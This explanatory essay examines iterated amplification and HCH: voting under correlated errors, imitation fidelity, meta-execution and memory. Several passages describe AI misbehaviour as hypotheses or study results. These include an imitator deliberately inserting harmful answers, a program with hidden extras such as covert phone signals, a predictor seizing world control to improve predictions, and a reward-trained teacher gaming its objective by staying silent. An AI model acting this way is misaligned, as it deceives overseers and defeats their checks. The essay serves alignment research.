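Tasks with several steps are harder. Each copy may have its own plan, and a vote for one copy's first step commits the group to that copy's plan. If that copy then fails, the others can't carry on, because they don't know what it intended. Christiano argues that the copies must agree on a plan that any of them could continue. The copies also need roughly equal ability. Even if a malicious superintelligence is unlikely to join a group with two ordinary people, it will probably win the argument if it does.

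Discussion also takes time away from the work itself, so each gain in reliability costs some ability. Suppose that one round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the group's ability but multiplies its failure rate by R′. One round of reliability amplification subtracts Δ from its ability and divides the failure rate by R. The group can improve in both respects if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, if a capability round multiplies failures by 100 and a reliability round divides them by 10, it takes two reliability rounds to offset one capability round. The capability round must then add more than twice as much ability as each reliability round removes. Christiano thought a suitable procedure quite plausibly exists, but was far from certain.

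He thought IDA would need a procedure like this if it works by imitation, unless the capability step itself can be made robust. A reinforcement learner already has some protection. If its overseer gives the wrong score 1% of the time, the average score for a very bad action changes only slightly, and the learner will still avoid it.

To test whether an explicit procedure is needed, Richard Möhn added failures to the overseer in the 2018 system. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* describes his first experiments, which used a small version of the system. X learned to be more reliable than the team that trained it. This is likely because random failures follow no pattern, so a network that sees many examples learns the usual answer instead. If so, distillation works a little like a vote across the training examples. It would not protect against a mistake that the team makes consistently,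 because X would learn that mistake too. Möhn warned that such small experiments yield few insights, but he found this result encouraging.

### Shared mistakes and different people

Readers of Christiano's proposal objected that it relies on the agents being independent, since combining three identical agents achieves nothing. His definition sets aside the harder case of attacks, which are inputs that make every copy misbehave.

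The same problem arises with ordinary mistakes. If a program that makes random choices is right at least two-thirds of the time on every input, running it repeatedly and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error fall exponentially with the number of runs. This guarantee requires the program to meet that threshold on every input. An imitator that is right on 99% of questions may be wrong every time on the other 1%, and asking it again won't help with those.

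*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the corresponding limit for language models. As the number of samples from a single model grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. For the tree with Hugh's misconceptions, this share is 99.9% at each position, so the accuracy of the whole tree is again 33%.

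One can also express the limit as an effective number of voters. If N voters have an average correlation of ρ between them, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, their vote is about as steady as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred voters count as about nine, and no number of voters ever counts as more than ten. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the variance of the vote, which stops shrinking as N grows. In the tree, if Hugh also makes random mistakes on 1% of the remaining questions, the correlation between two copies is only about 0.09. A correlation that would do little harm to a single vote is enough to ruin an answer that depends on a thousand of them.

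Asking one model the same question several times helps when its mistakes vary. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a result by Wang and colleagues in which voting among several answers from one model raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Correct calculations all end in the same number, while faulty ones tend to end in many different numbers, so the right answer can win even if fewer than half of the samples reach it. Voting can fail on questions with a common misconception, because the wrong answers agree too.

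Adding people helps mostly to the extent that their mistakes fall on different questions. Suppose three people each have misconceptions about 0.1% of questions, independently of one another, and random mistakes are rare enough to ignore. At each position in the tree, the system takes the majority answer from imitations of the three. At least two of them are wrong on about three questions in a million, so the chance of a correct final answer rises from 33% to 99.7%. If all three share a tenth of their misconceptions, the chance is only about 89%.

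The overlap in errors may be large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation was substantially higher for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, but giving weaker models the same weight as the best one may also explain part of it.

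Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap more than those of people from different professions. But a team drawn from one profession may share many assumptions, in which case adding more people from that profession would help little. People with different backgrounds also bring different knowledge. In a forum discussion of IDA, one participant noted that he could answer questions about Berkeley's culture that another couldn't, while the other knew more about Wikipedia's.

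Using several people has drawbacks. Christiano and colleagues say one advantage of copies is that there are no politics or conflicting preferences to manage. X also learns its goal from H, so if several people take turns as H, X may learn an inconsistent mixture of their goals. It seems sensible to use different people to check facts and arguments, where an outside view is most useful, and to leave the final judgment to one person or an agreed procedure.

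### One round of amplification

A critic of IDA argued on a forum that reliable imitations of suitable people would do as well without repeating the process. Human researchers improve AI systems, so good imitations of them could do the same, only faster. They could read about IDA and carry it out themselves if they decided it was the best approach, or use a better method if they found one, which a system with IDA built in could not do.

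Another forum user replied that nobody has such imitations, and that most plans to create them would require knowledge that could just as easily be used to build a dangerous AI first. The imitators available in practice are likely to be rough copies that behave sensibly only briefly and in familiar situations, and IDA is an attempt to build something useful and safe out of them. The critic accepted that iteration could be valuable for especially limited imitators.

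The critic then proposed a single, very large round of amplification as a compromise. The critic argued that a large enough group of intelligent people with unlimited time could solve almost anything HCH could, and that the output of the best 100 or 1,000 researchers might be enough. If imitating each researcher separately were impractical, a model could learn to approximate the group's output, much as a physicist treats a distant cluster of stars as one mass. Using only one round would avoid the errors that build up through repeated distillation.

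Whether this works depends on how deep the tree has to be. Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to learn from each team. With four levels and ten subquestions per copy, one example takes 1,111 calls, so a single large round needs about 11 million. Iteration needs 10,000 calls for the first level and 110,000 for each of the other three, because every example then takes one call to H′ and ten to the latest assistant. The total is 340,000. The single round takes about 33 times as many calls, which developers might accept for simplicity. With ten levels, each example takes 1.1 billion calls and the single round needs 11 trillion, while iteration needs one million. The critic's approximation of the group might reduce the larger figure, but somebody would still have to produce good examples of the group's output to train it on.

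A similar calculation applies to errors. Let *p* be the chance that H′ makes a mistake and δ the extra chance of error that each distillation adds. As long as errors are rare and every subanswer matters, each level has ten times the error of the one below it, plus *p* + δ. After four levels the total is about

1,111(*p* + δ)

A single large round followed by one distillation gives a final error of about 1,111*p* + δ. If *p* and δ are both 0.001%, that is about 1.1%, compared with about 2.2% with iteration. Iteration does add errors, as the critic says, but most of the growth comes from the size of the tree, which is the same in both methods. Möhn's result suggests that δ may even be negative if the team's mistakes are random. But the errors that distillation does introduce are harder to remove, because every call to the same X is likely to repeat them.

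A related question came up in the discussion about Berkeley and Wikipedia, which concerned how IDA could come to exceed human abilities. If a model can learn hard tasks from an amplified team's answers, why can't it learn them directly from a person's answers? One reply was that it could. Developers can improve a model by collecting more examples or better ones. They could reach human level through quantity alone, but alternating between the two should be much more efficient.

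Another reply used Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Humans eventually proved it, but a model might need 10,000 examples of proofs that difficult, and nobody could supply them. One could instead train the model on exam questions, which people can answer in large numbers. The trained model answers such questions instantly, so a person working with it for an hour can solve harder problems, and those solutions become the next set of examples. The contributor doubted that this process would lead to a proof of the theorem, and said he would be surprised to see a valid one if the person in the tree had only average mathematical ability.

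A round of amplification can be useful even if it improves performance only slightly. According to Christiano and colleagues, if a team of ten copies performs 10% better than one copy, the team's answers are still worth learning from. In the simplest picture, which leaves out distillation, each round just doubles the time a person has to think. One round turns a day into two days, which may help very little, but 13 rounds turn it into 8,192 days, or about 22 years. A single round could match this only if it multiplied thinking time by 8,192.

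More rounds are not always better, though. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a related process in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each step can fail, so adding steps adds chances of failure, but with fewer steps each overseer must supervise a system far beyond its own ability. Even with the best number of steps, the chance of success stayed below 52% in the paper's numerical examples when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. A chess player with that advantage would expect to score about 91%. The model covers oversight of systems that may work against their overseers, so its figures don't carry over to a tree of cooperative copies. But IDA's designers face a similar choice between a few large rounds and many small ones, and the best number will depend on how often their imitator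 fails.

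## How faithful must the imitation be?

An imitator may fail to match Hugh because it makes mistakes or because it is pursuing a different goal. Two imitations could agree with Hugh on the same 99% of questions, while one makes ordinary mistakes on the rest and the other deliberately gives harmful answers. Developers couldn't tell from the percentage alone which one they have.

### What an exact copy would carry over

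An exact copy of a person has the person's good intentions as well as skills, so nobody has to write those intentions down. Christiano's copycat AI, for example, won't plot to take over the world unless its user would.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought exact imitation was the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach, though he doubted that the approach could work. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his objections in 2018 with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky explained the idea's appeal with a problem he calls "X-and-only-X". Suppose trainers reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program to check that it does, which is X. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals, and a score for X doesn't penalise hidden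 extras like this. An exact copy of an honest programmer would write the same program as the programmer, without hidden extras.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid this problem, but he didn't find it plausible and wasn't relying on it. He hoped to use a smarter overseer that could see some of the weaker agent's reasoning and so detect when an action served a hidden purpose. He calls this informed oversight. He also wanted methods for finding situations where an agent is likely to behave badly, or for proving that it won't. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either informed oversight or reliability turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed".

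### Which differences are harmless?

Yudkowsky argued that how quickly the protection disappears as the imitation gets worse depends on the kind of difference. If the imitation is exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, it probably won't hide phone signals in a program. If its outputs are merely close to his by some numerical measure, the protection disappears quickly, because an adversary can choose small changes that do great damage. If people merely can't tell the imitation from a human, it gives no protection against harms they can't detect, such as the signals hidden in the Rubik's Cube program.

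Christiano showed in *Against mimicry* that the closest imitation may be useless. In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. The developers would want it to stack them slowly, but on many natural measures of likeness, its best imitation is to fail every time, because failing matches what the person does in 5% of trials and a slow success matches nothing the person ever does.

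Christiano later said he mainly had in mind an AI imitating an amplified agent. In IDA, the assistant has to copy a team more capable than itself, so it may face the robot's problem in every round. Where it falls short of the team, its trainers need it to be slower or answer fewer questions, but a measure of likeness may not score those shortfalls above worse ones.

### Is imitation harder than doing better?

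Yudkowsky argued, and Christiano completely agreed, that exactly imitating someone usually takes more ability than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. Likewise, a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

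An AI that can imitate a person exactly must be able to learn about systems as complex as a human brain, and Yudkowsky saw no way such an AI could be less than a superintelligence. Developers might therefore be able to build dangerous AI long before they could build the imitator, and the imitator would itself be a powerful AI that nobody yet had reason to trust. He thought that even imitating people with an IQ of 90 for a day, well enough that the imitations stay sensible inside a strange bureaucracy of copies, would require an AI capable of impressive engineering and of deceiving its developers.

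In a later forum discussion, one participant said that a planning AI needs to model people only as closely as its goal requires, while an imitator must also reproduce quirks that are irrelevant to the task. Another replied that an imitator has to predict people only in situations they actually meet, while a planner must consider many that never happen. Whether imitation is harder than planning therefore depends on the task. When the task is dividing questions, most of a person's quirks may never come up.

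Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that the imitations can be bad. They would "mess up all over the place", and amplification would have to cope with that. He needed them to contain no optimisation towards harmful ends, so that being less intelligent wouldn't make them less safe. This replaces the requirement that the imitation be faithful with one about how the imitator works internally, which nobody can check by comparing its answers with Hugh's.

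Yudkowsky stated what would have to be true for him to take a practical interest in imperfect imitation. He wrote D for the amount of imperfection allowed. A D-imitation copies a person with that much imperfection, and a DD-imitation copies, again imperfectly, an amplified group of D-imitations. His conditions were as follows:

- Developers can build AIs able to learn both kinds of imitation before some other AI ends the world.
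- Both kinds reliably preserve the goodness of the people they imitate.
- A group of D-imitations can do something powerful enough to remove the danger from other AIs, the good intentions of its members govern what the whole group does, and both facts survive the second imitation.
- Developers can get faithful imitations, either from one AI they trust or from many they mostly don't trust.

It seemed to him that trusting one AI assumed the problem was already solved, since a method for making a powerful AI imitate faithfully could presumably make it do other things safely too. If the developers used many untrusted AIs instead, he wanted the method to need samples from perhaps 100 trustworthy people and to slow the system down by a factor closer to 20 than to a million. Christiano was stricter about speed and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless, but he didn't think needing a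 million people would rule the scheme out.

### Could the imitator itself be dangerous?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the claim that an advanced imitator would probably cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans extremely poorly, and its training pushes it to imitate them well.

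The opposing arguments are mostly about what goes on inside the imitator. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a forum post, points out that human decisions come from planning, so a model that learns to reproduce them should learn something like a planner, which might plan for its own goals. In a version that Cohen and Hutter trace to Yudkowsky, a part of the predictor has the goal of predicting accurately and chooses what to pay attention to. It tries to seize control of the world because more resources would improve its predictions.

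Cohen and Hutter answer that such a planner would have no reason to believe it could affect the world. Its past choices affected only a computation that ended when the program output its prediction. A model of its situation that includes only those effects explains the evidence as well as one that also describes how its choices could alter events outside the program, though they never have. The first model is simpler, so they expect the planner to use it.

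This is a reasonable argument that a nearly perfect imitator would not suddenly seize power. It is less useful for building a large tree of copies, because it is about extinction and assumes the imitation is good overall. A copy that behaved like Hugh in all but one message in a million would pass almost any test of overall quality.

### A million human samples

Yudkowsky's example of such a predictor grew out of an idea Christiano mentioned in conversation. Developers would train a million varied predictors, hoping that at least one had faithful prediction as its only goal. Where the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask a real human and remove those that predicted badly.

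Suppose that a run of the whole system involves a quadrillion messages, and that an attacker could corrupt the result through any of a billion of them. A bad predictor gives each of those billion messages a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced with a harmful one. Each run will then contain about a thousand harmful messages. But to make room for them, the predictor has to take only one-millionth of the probability away from the messages a human might really send. When a real human sends a message, the bad predictor's odds relative to an honest one therefore fall by a factor of just 0.999999. After a million samples the factor is

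0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 0.37

so the bad predictor is still more than a third as credible as it was. It takes seven million samples to reduce its odds about a thousandfold. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million because, among a million predictors, some could gain a thousandfold advantage through lucky bets. Each sample is a day of human thought, so at 250 working days a year, 14 million samples take 56,000 years of work. He suspected that the developers might need that many for every bad predictor. He also didn't see how they could find the disagreements without comparing impossibly large tables, containing the probability of every message a human might send.

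Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, however small the probabilities. He gave no method, and called this a tricky maths problem of a kind that is usually either impossible or much easier than the rest of alignment. He had also become pessimistic about using a large collection of predictors, partly because a million might not be enough.

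### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that can leave a bad predictor in the collection and still avoid its harmful answers. The imitator keeps a set of models of the human, each weighted by how well it has predicted the human's actions so far. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those it takes seriously. A model stays on the list if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
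2. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any model on the list gives it.
3. It acts according to those probabilities. Because the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the human to choose.

For example, suppose one model assigns 70% probability to Hugh dividing a question and 30% to him answering it, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator divides with probability 60%, answers with probability 30%, and asks Hugh the remaining 10% of the time. If a third model assigns 100% probability to Hugh doing something else, the imitator always asks him.

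In Yudkowsky's example, the honest model gives the harmful message a probability of zero, so the imitator never sends it. The bad predictor remains on the list, but it only makes the imitator query a person about once in a million vulnerable messages. A run with a billion such messages would still produce about a thousand queries, and further bad predictors would add more. The imitator can also avoid the impossible tables by drawing a message from one model and keeping it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any listed model gives it, divided by the first model's probability. If it doesn't keep the message, it queries a person.

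Earlier theoretical work on imitation assumed that the environment restarts after each attempt. Here it never does, which suits a case such as a salesperson's relationship with a client. However, the proofs require the true model of the human to be in the set from the beginning, and α to be well below that model's initial weight, *w*, which the designers have to estimate without knowing which model is true. The chance that the true model ever drops off the list is then at most α/*w*. The results about events also require the world to respond the same way whether the imitator or the human acts.

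If θₜ is the probability of asking at step *t*, and there are |A| possible actions, then the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12)

This sum is finite, so requests become rarer, but they may never stop. For example, if θₜ fell as 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps and continue making them forever.

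Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, any of whom will leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. No client needs a recommendation on most steps, so these requests covered about 4% of the recommendations. The guarantee is far weaker than these results. With the example's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal initial weights, the formula allows a total of about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

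A further theorem limits how probable an event can be with the imitator if it would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout. But this limit shrinks only slowly as the event becomes less likely under the human. The theorem gives the strongest protection against actions the human would never take.

In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Christiano questioned how often the imitator would have to query the human. Suppose there are N models of the human, all but one of them bad, and each bad model makes its harmful prediction at a different time. The imitator then has to query the human N times. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/*w*, and for a model of a real person *w* may be smaller than 1/2^(10¹⁴). Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least that bad, but thought it unrealistic. He argued that most wrong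 models will fail together at first, so each answer from the human should eliminate a large share of them.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy then sketched a rule that needs fewer requests to the human, for the case in which the human always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose the bad models have a total weight of at most ε and the true model has a weight of at least δ. The imitator asks the human only when neither of two possible answers leads by more than ε. Early requests each remove about half the remaining weight, and later ones each remove at least one model, so the total number of requests is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano accepted that this settled the question for such humans.

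This is close to his 2018 guess, since removing a bad predictor takes at most about one sample. But it leaves out the difficulty in Yudkowsky's example, where the randomness of human behaviour conceals the bad predictor. Christiano expected that case to take about (ε/δ)² requests, and thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. Cohen guessed that bad models would have less weight than the true one, because they must compute both what the human would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a short program can sometimes generate a longer one and run it, so a part isn't always simpler than the whole. Neither exchange produced a practical method.

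The number of requests matters more in IDA than for a single imitator. Christiano noted that a tree of N calls may need each call's added risk to be as low as 1/N, which would require the number of requests to rise at least in proportion to N. Cohen thought his guarantees could extend across repeated rounds of distillation but would weaken with each round.

### Training on top of an imitator

In a later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about imitators that don't ask. They study a common way of training language models. Developers start with a model that predicts human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase some reward, with a penalty if the new model moves too far from the predictor. Developers hope the penalty keeps the model's behaviour human.

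The difficulty arises in new situations. One hypothesis that fits all past data as well as the truth does is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the reward. If describing the extra behaviour takes 20 bits, a predictor that favours simple explanations gives this hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. An imitator that just samples from its predictions would then act on it about once in a million times. A model trained for reward can act on it every time and incur only a one-time penalty equal to the logarithm of a million. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

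Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They rewarded an AI teacher when its student, played by the original Mixtral, gave replies with positive sentiment. They also limited how far the teacher could depart from Mixtral's own predictions over the whole conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher could reliably do something that Mixtral would do in about one in *e*¹⁰, or 22,000, conversations. With a limit of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply received a neutral score of half a point. When another language model compared this version's teaching with the original Mixtral's, it judged the original's better 89% of the time. The 10-nat version also moved towards silence, but less completely.

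The researchers doubted that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 consists of a teacher repeatedly answering a student with silence. If they are right, a model can stay close to an imitator while moving far from the people being imitated. The experiment was small and didn't show that the best strategy for getting reward is generally simple. The theorem also concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run.

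So in IDA, an imitator may be good enough when the tree samples its answers but unsafe when another process searches for high-scoring ones. In Christiano's preferred variant of HCH, a reinforcement learner maximises a human's evaluation, and keeping it close to an imitator would not be enough to make it safe. In theory, the imitator that asks for help solves the problem, because if the true model is on its list, it gives no action more probability than the human does. But Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build one. They suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on that where failure could be catastrophic.

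### How well do current models imitate particular people?

Experiments with real people test a much weaker kind of fidelity. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. Each agent answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), these agents scored about 85%, while agents that knew only demographic facts scored about 70%. The scores are normalised by each person's own consistency, so if people repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later, an agent that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%.

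Accuracy varied widely by question in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which reports the experiment. Agents running on GPT-4o matched 89% of answers about why a participant wasn't living with both parents at 16, which may well come up in an interview about someone's life. They matched only 51% on whether the United States would fight in another world war within ten years, about as well as a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. They matched 33% on whether the government spends too much, too little or the right amount on space exploration, no better than picking one of the three at random.

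High accuracy doesn't always mean that an agent imitates the individual well. The agents matched 78% of participants' answers on whether men are better suited to politics than women, but their answers correlated with the participants' at only 0.28. An agent could reach 78% by always giving the majority view, if about four people in five held it.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) presents a larger dataset for building such "digital twins". It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions, which they took an average of 2.42 hours each to answer over four rounds. The questions cover personality, economic choices and pricing, and 85 of them measure cognitive ability. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from these data are about 72% accurate, or 88% when normalised, which implies that the people themselves repeated about 82% of their answers. The paper calls every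 twin "lossy" by design, and its standard, that a similar person could have behaved as the twin does, is far below the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a harder test with new kinds of material. Each twin received its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, and then both answered the same further questions. The researchers measured correlation as well as accuracy, and found systematic distortion in the twins' answers.

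The model Centaur learns from experiments instead of interviews. Its developers trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. That is only about 170 choices per person, so Centaur can learn much more from the data about how people in general behave in such experiments than about any one participant.

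Other work tries to reproduce whole populations. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a system small enough to run on a laptop with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two much larger models from the same year. On opinion surveys, each of the three had a total error of about six percentage points in its predicted shares of answers. On new questions, the larger models did better, with errors of 3.7 and 3.3 points, compared with 4.7 for the small system. But a model can get these shares right and still be wrong about individuals. If half of a population says yes and half says no, a model that assigns the answers at random gets the shares right but matches only about half of the people.

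### From survey answers to reasoning

A survey question asks for a short reply, usually from a fixed list, and the researcher records only the reply. H's job in IDA is to work through a problem in many steps. An imitator that makes the same choice as Hugh 90% of the time at each of 20 successive steps will follow his whole course of reasoning only about 12% of the time. That may not matter, because another way of dividing the problem can be just as good. It does matter if the imitator departs from Hugh at the step where he would have noticed a false subanswer or admitted that he was stuck.

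Agreement with Hugh can be the wrong goal. If Hugh gets a probability question wrong, a twin that answers it correctly scores lower on agreement, even though it would be more useful as H. Developers want an imitator to share Hugh's honesty and willingness to take instructions, but would prefer that it not share his arithmetic errors. A single accuracy figure counts both kinds of difference the same way.

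A more relevant test would give Hugh and his imitator the same hard problem, let each ask subquestions, and give both the same answers, including a few persuasive false ones. Researchers could then compare which answers each rejects and when each gives up. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the interview study didn't put its agents in conversation with judges, let alone judges who knew the participants well, and didn't follow the agents over time. The proposed test would still probably miss a predictor that misbehaves once in a million messages, since catching it would take about as many trials as in Yudkowsky's example.

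## How does a one-shot imitator differ from a human who keeps memory?

Suppose Hugh and his imitator have each finished one hard problem and begin a second. Hugh remembers the first, so he can reuse a result, avoid a method that failed, and perhaps work faster. An imitator that starts fresh can do these things only if somebody gives it a record of the earlier work.

A one-shot imitator is a function π that takes a question x and returns an answer a:

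a = π(x)

Developers reset it after each answer, so its earlier questions make no difference. A stateful unit answers from its whole history:

aₜ = π(x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₜ)

One can also put everything that matters about the history into a state, s, and write

(aₜ, sₜ) = F(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

F takes a question and the current state, returns an answer and a new state, and keeps nothing itself. A one-shot imitator could therefore do whatever a stateful unit does, if each question came with the complete state and the imitator could read all of it. A software agent's state is a file that developers can save, copy and load, but nobody can write out the state of Hugh's brain, so anyone who takes over from him has to work from notes.

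### Three places to keep state

A unit's working context is whatever it has read, written and thought during the current episode. Hugh's includes the question, the subanswers so far and any ideas he hasn't written down. This context disappears when the episode ends, and in experiments with people it may disappear sooner. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide reasoning among many people, considers workers who have 15 minutes each. A worker who asks a subquestion has to wait for the answer, and stopping the clock during the wait would give that worker extra time to think. So Ought prefers to hand the job to another worker, who sees the same page but not the first worker's unwritten thoughts, which means the first worker has to write down anything the next one will need.

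An external store holds notes, documents and pointers, which are short labels that lead to longer material, as a page number leads to a page. It survives resets. In one of Ought's simplest schemes, workers take turns at a question x, and each receives the previous worker's partial answer and the number of turns left. For three workers, the scheme is

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker starts with a blank page, marked "init", and the outermost gives the final answer. Ought considers this arrangement much more powerful than asking one worker, if each worker has time to read the old notes and write new ones.

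Companies now run AI agents in a similar way. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes agents that investigate suspicious events on computers. A "Director" agent keeps a journal to measure progress and identify dead ends, and the other agents receive instructions on how to interpret it. One early entry lists key questions about the user's role, the type of machine and the sources of its logs.

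State can also include changes in the person's own skills. After reading fifty contracts, Hugh spots an odd clause in the next one at once, and probably couldn't list everything he checks. The corresponding change in a model is to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

An external store can replace the working context as long as Hugh knows what to write down. It works well for facts, partial results, plans and lists of failed attempts, but less well for details that seemed unimportant at the time, because Hugh has to guess what a later copy will need. A store can replace a skill if somebody can turn the skill into instructions or a program. But each new copy has to read the instructions, and following them for the first time is slower than working from practice. If nobody can explain the skill, as with the translator who can't say how he translates, the store can only hold examples,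 and each copy has to learn from them again. Whether short-lived copies can master a hard subject this way is a separate dispute.

### Weak HCH, strong HCH and meta-execution

A copy in weak HCH can read its own question and the answers to its subquestions. It can write subquestions and a reply. The reply goes to the copy that asked, and nothing else remains.

This still allows a kind of memory, because a copy can put its notes into a subquestion and ask the next copy to continue. Zhu argues in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* that weak HCH can reproduce one person thinking for a long time, and therefore a team of such people, a team of teams, and eventually the mental work of an economy the size of the United States economy. But every note has to fit into a message that one copy can read, and some proposals keep messages very short for security. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a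 million items, which can't begin because no message can carry the list to the first copy.

Pointers remove this limit in strong HCH. A copy can receive the message "sort [list]", where [list] is a pointer that it may open or pass on unopened. The copy can ask others to sort each half of [list] and then to merge the results, so no copy sees more than a few items at a time. Copies can also send follow-up messages to a copy that remembers their earlier exchange.

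A commenter on Christiano's work saw a problem with letting H send repeated follow-up messages to the same assistant. If the assistant is already more capable than H, H has little reason to divide questions or manage anything, and can just keep asking it to make progress. The scheme then becomes one long-running agent. The commenter thought this might also work, but saw it as trading security for ability. Developers could tell H not to do it, but they would lose some of the benefit of memory.

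Meta-execution is Christiano's attempt to specify strong HCH precisely enough to run. Its basic object is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A copy sees only a few messages at once. It can open a pointer, create an agent, send a message to an agent and see the reply, or finish by writing its own reply. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses part of a budget, which might be a billion operations for the whole task. A copy that asks an agent for help gives that agent part of its own share.

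Existing entries in the store never change. If a copy sorts a list, it gets a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the old one. Similarly, when agent A answers a question, the system keeps A unchanged and adds A′, which remembers the exchange. Christiano chose this design because copies that could overwrite memory would need to know who else relied on each entry, and would have to agree on rules for overwriting before they started. Without overwriting, a copy only has to work out which reply would help whoever asked. The design assumes software agents. With people, Ought would give A's notes to another worker and accept losing everything else A had in mind.

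Meta-execution also adds a level of indirection. In strong HCH, a copy receives a question and decides what to do about it. In meta-execution, a copy receives the question "what should an agent in this state do after this input?", with pointers to the state and the input. A tree of copies may work on the reply, which gives the agent's action and its new state. The tree therefore computes F, so copies that keep no memory can together simulate an agent that remembers.

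In Ought's illustration, the pointers divide a question into words and the words into letters, so a copy may learn only that some word begins with "R". This is extremely slow, but it has two advantages. Copies may be able to break up a dangerous input without any one of them reading all of it, as Christiano hoped. And if a copy chooses an action without opening a pointer, the system can reuse that choice whatever the pointer leads to. *What does meta-execution without indirection look like*, a forum reader's question, suggests that the version without indirection would start from the question the user wants answered. That version would still have pointers and could handle just as much material, so the main benefit of indirection is probably protection against dangerous inputs.

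### Running a program that nobody understands

Copies that keep no memory can run any computer program if they have external storage. In Ought's explanation, the copies together simulate a universal Turing machine, as the clerk with the paper tape did alone. Each copy performs one step and sees only one square of the tape. The tape is a chain of messages, each with pointers to its two neighbours, so it can be as long as necessary.

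Even weak HCH can do much of this without a store. The computation can be drawn as a grid in which each row shows the tape at one step, and the content of a square depends only on three squares in the row above. A copy that has to find the content of square 2,000 at step 1,000 can ask about squares 1,999, 2,000 and 2,001 at step 999, then apply the rule. If every copy asks three others, the last level of questions alone needs 3¹⁰⁰⁰ copies. But only about a million of the questions are different, so a system that saves its answers needs only about a million calls.

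The questions stay short because a 30-digit number can pick out any one of 10³⁰ steps. Weak HCH reaches its limit when the numbers no longer fit into a message. Two forum posts make this exact by working out which problems each scheme could solve if H were the best possible fast algorithm and training were perfect. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* showed that strong HCH can solve every problem in R, the class of problems that a computer can settle in finite time. It proved a more modest result for weak HCH, which *Weak HCH accesses EXP* later improved to EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. Strong HCH can solve more because pointers let a copy handle a number or a tape of any length by looking at one part of it.

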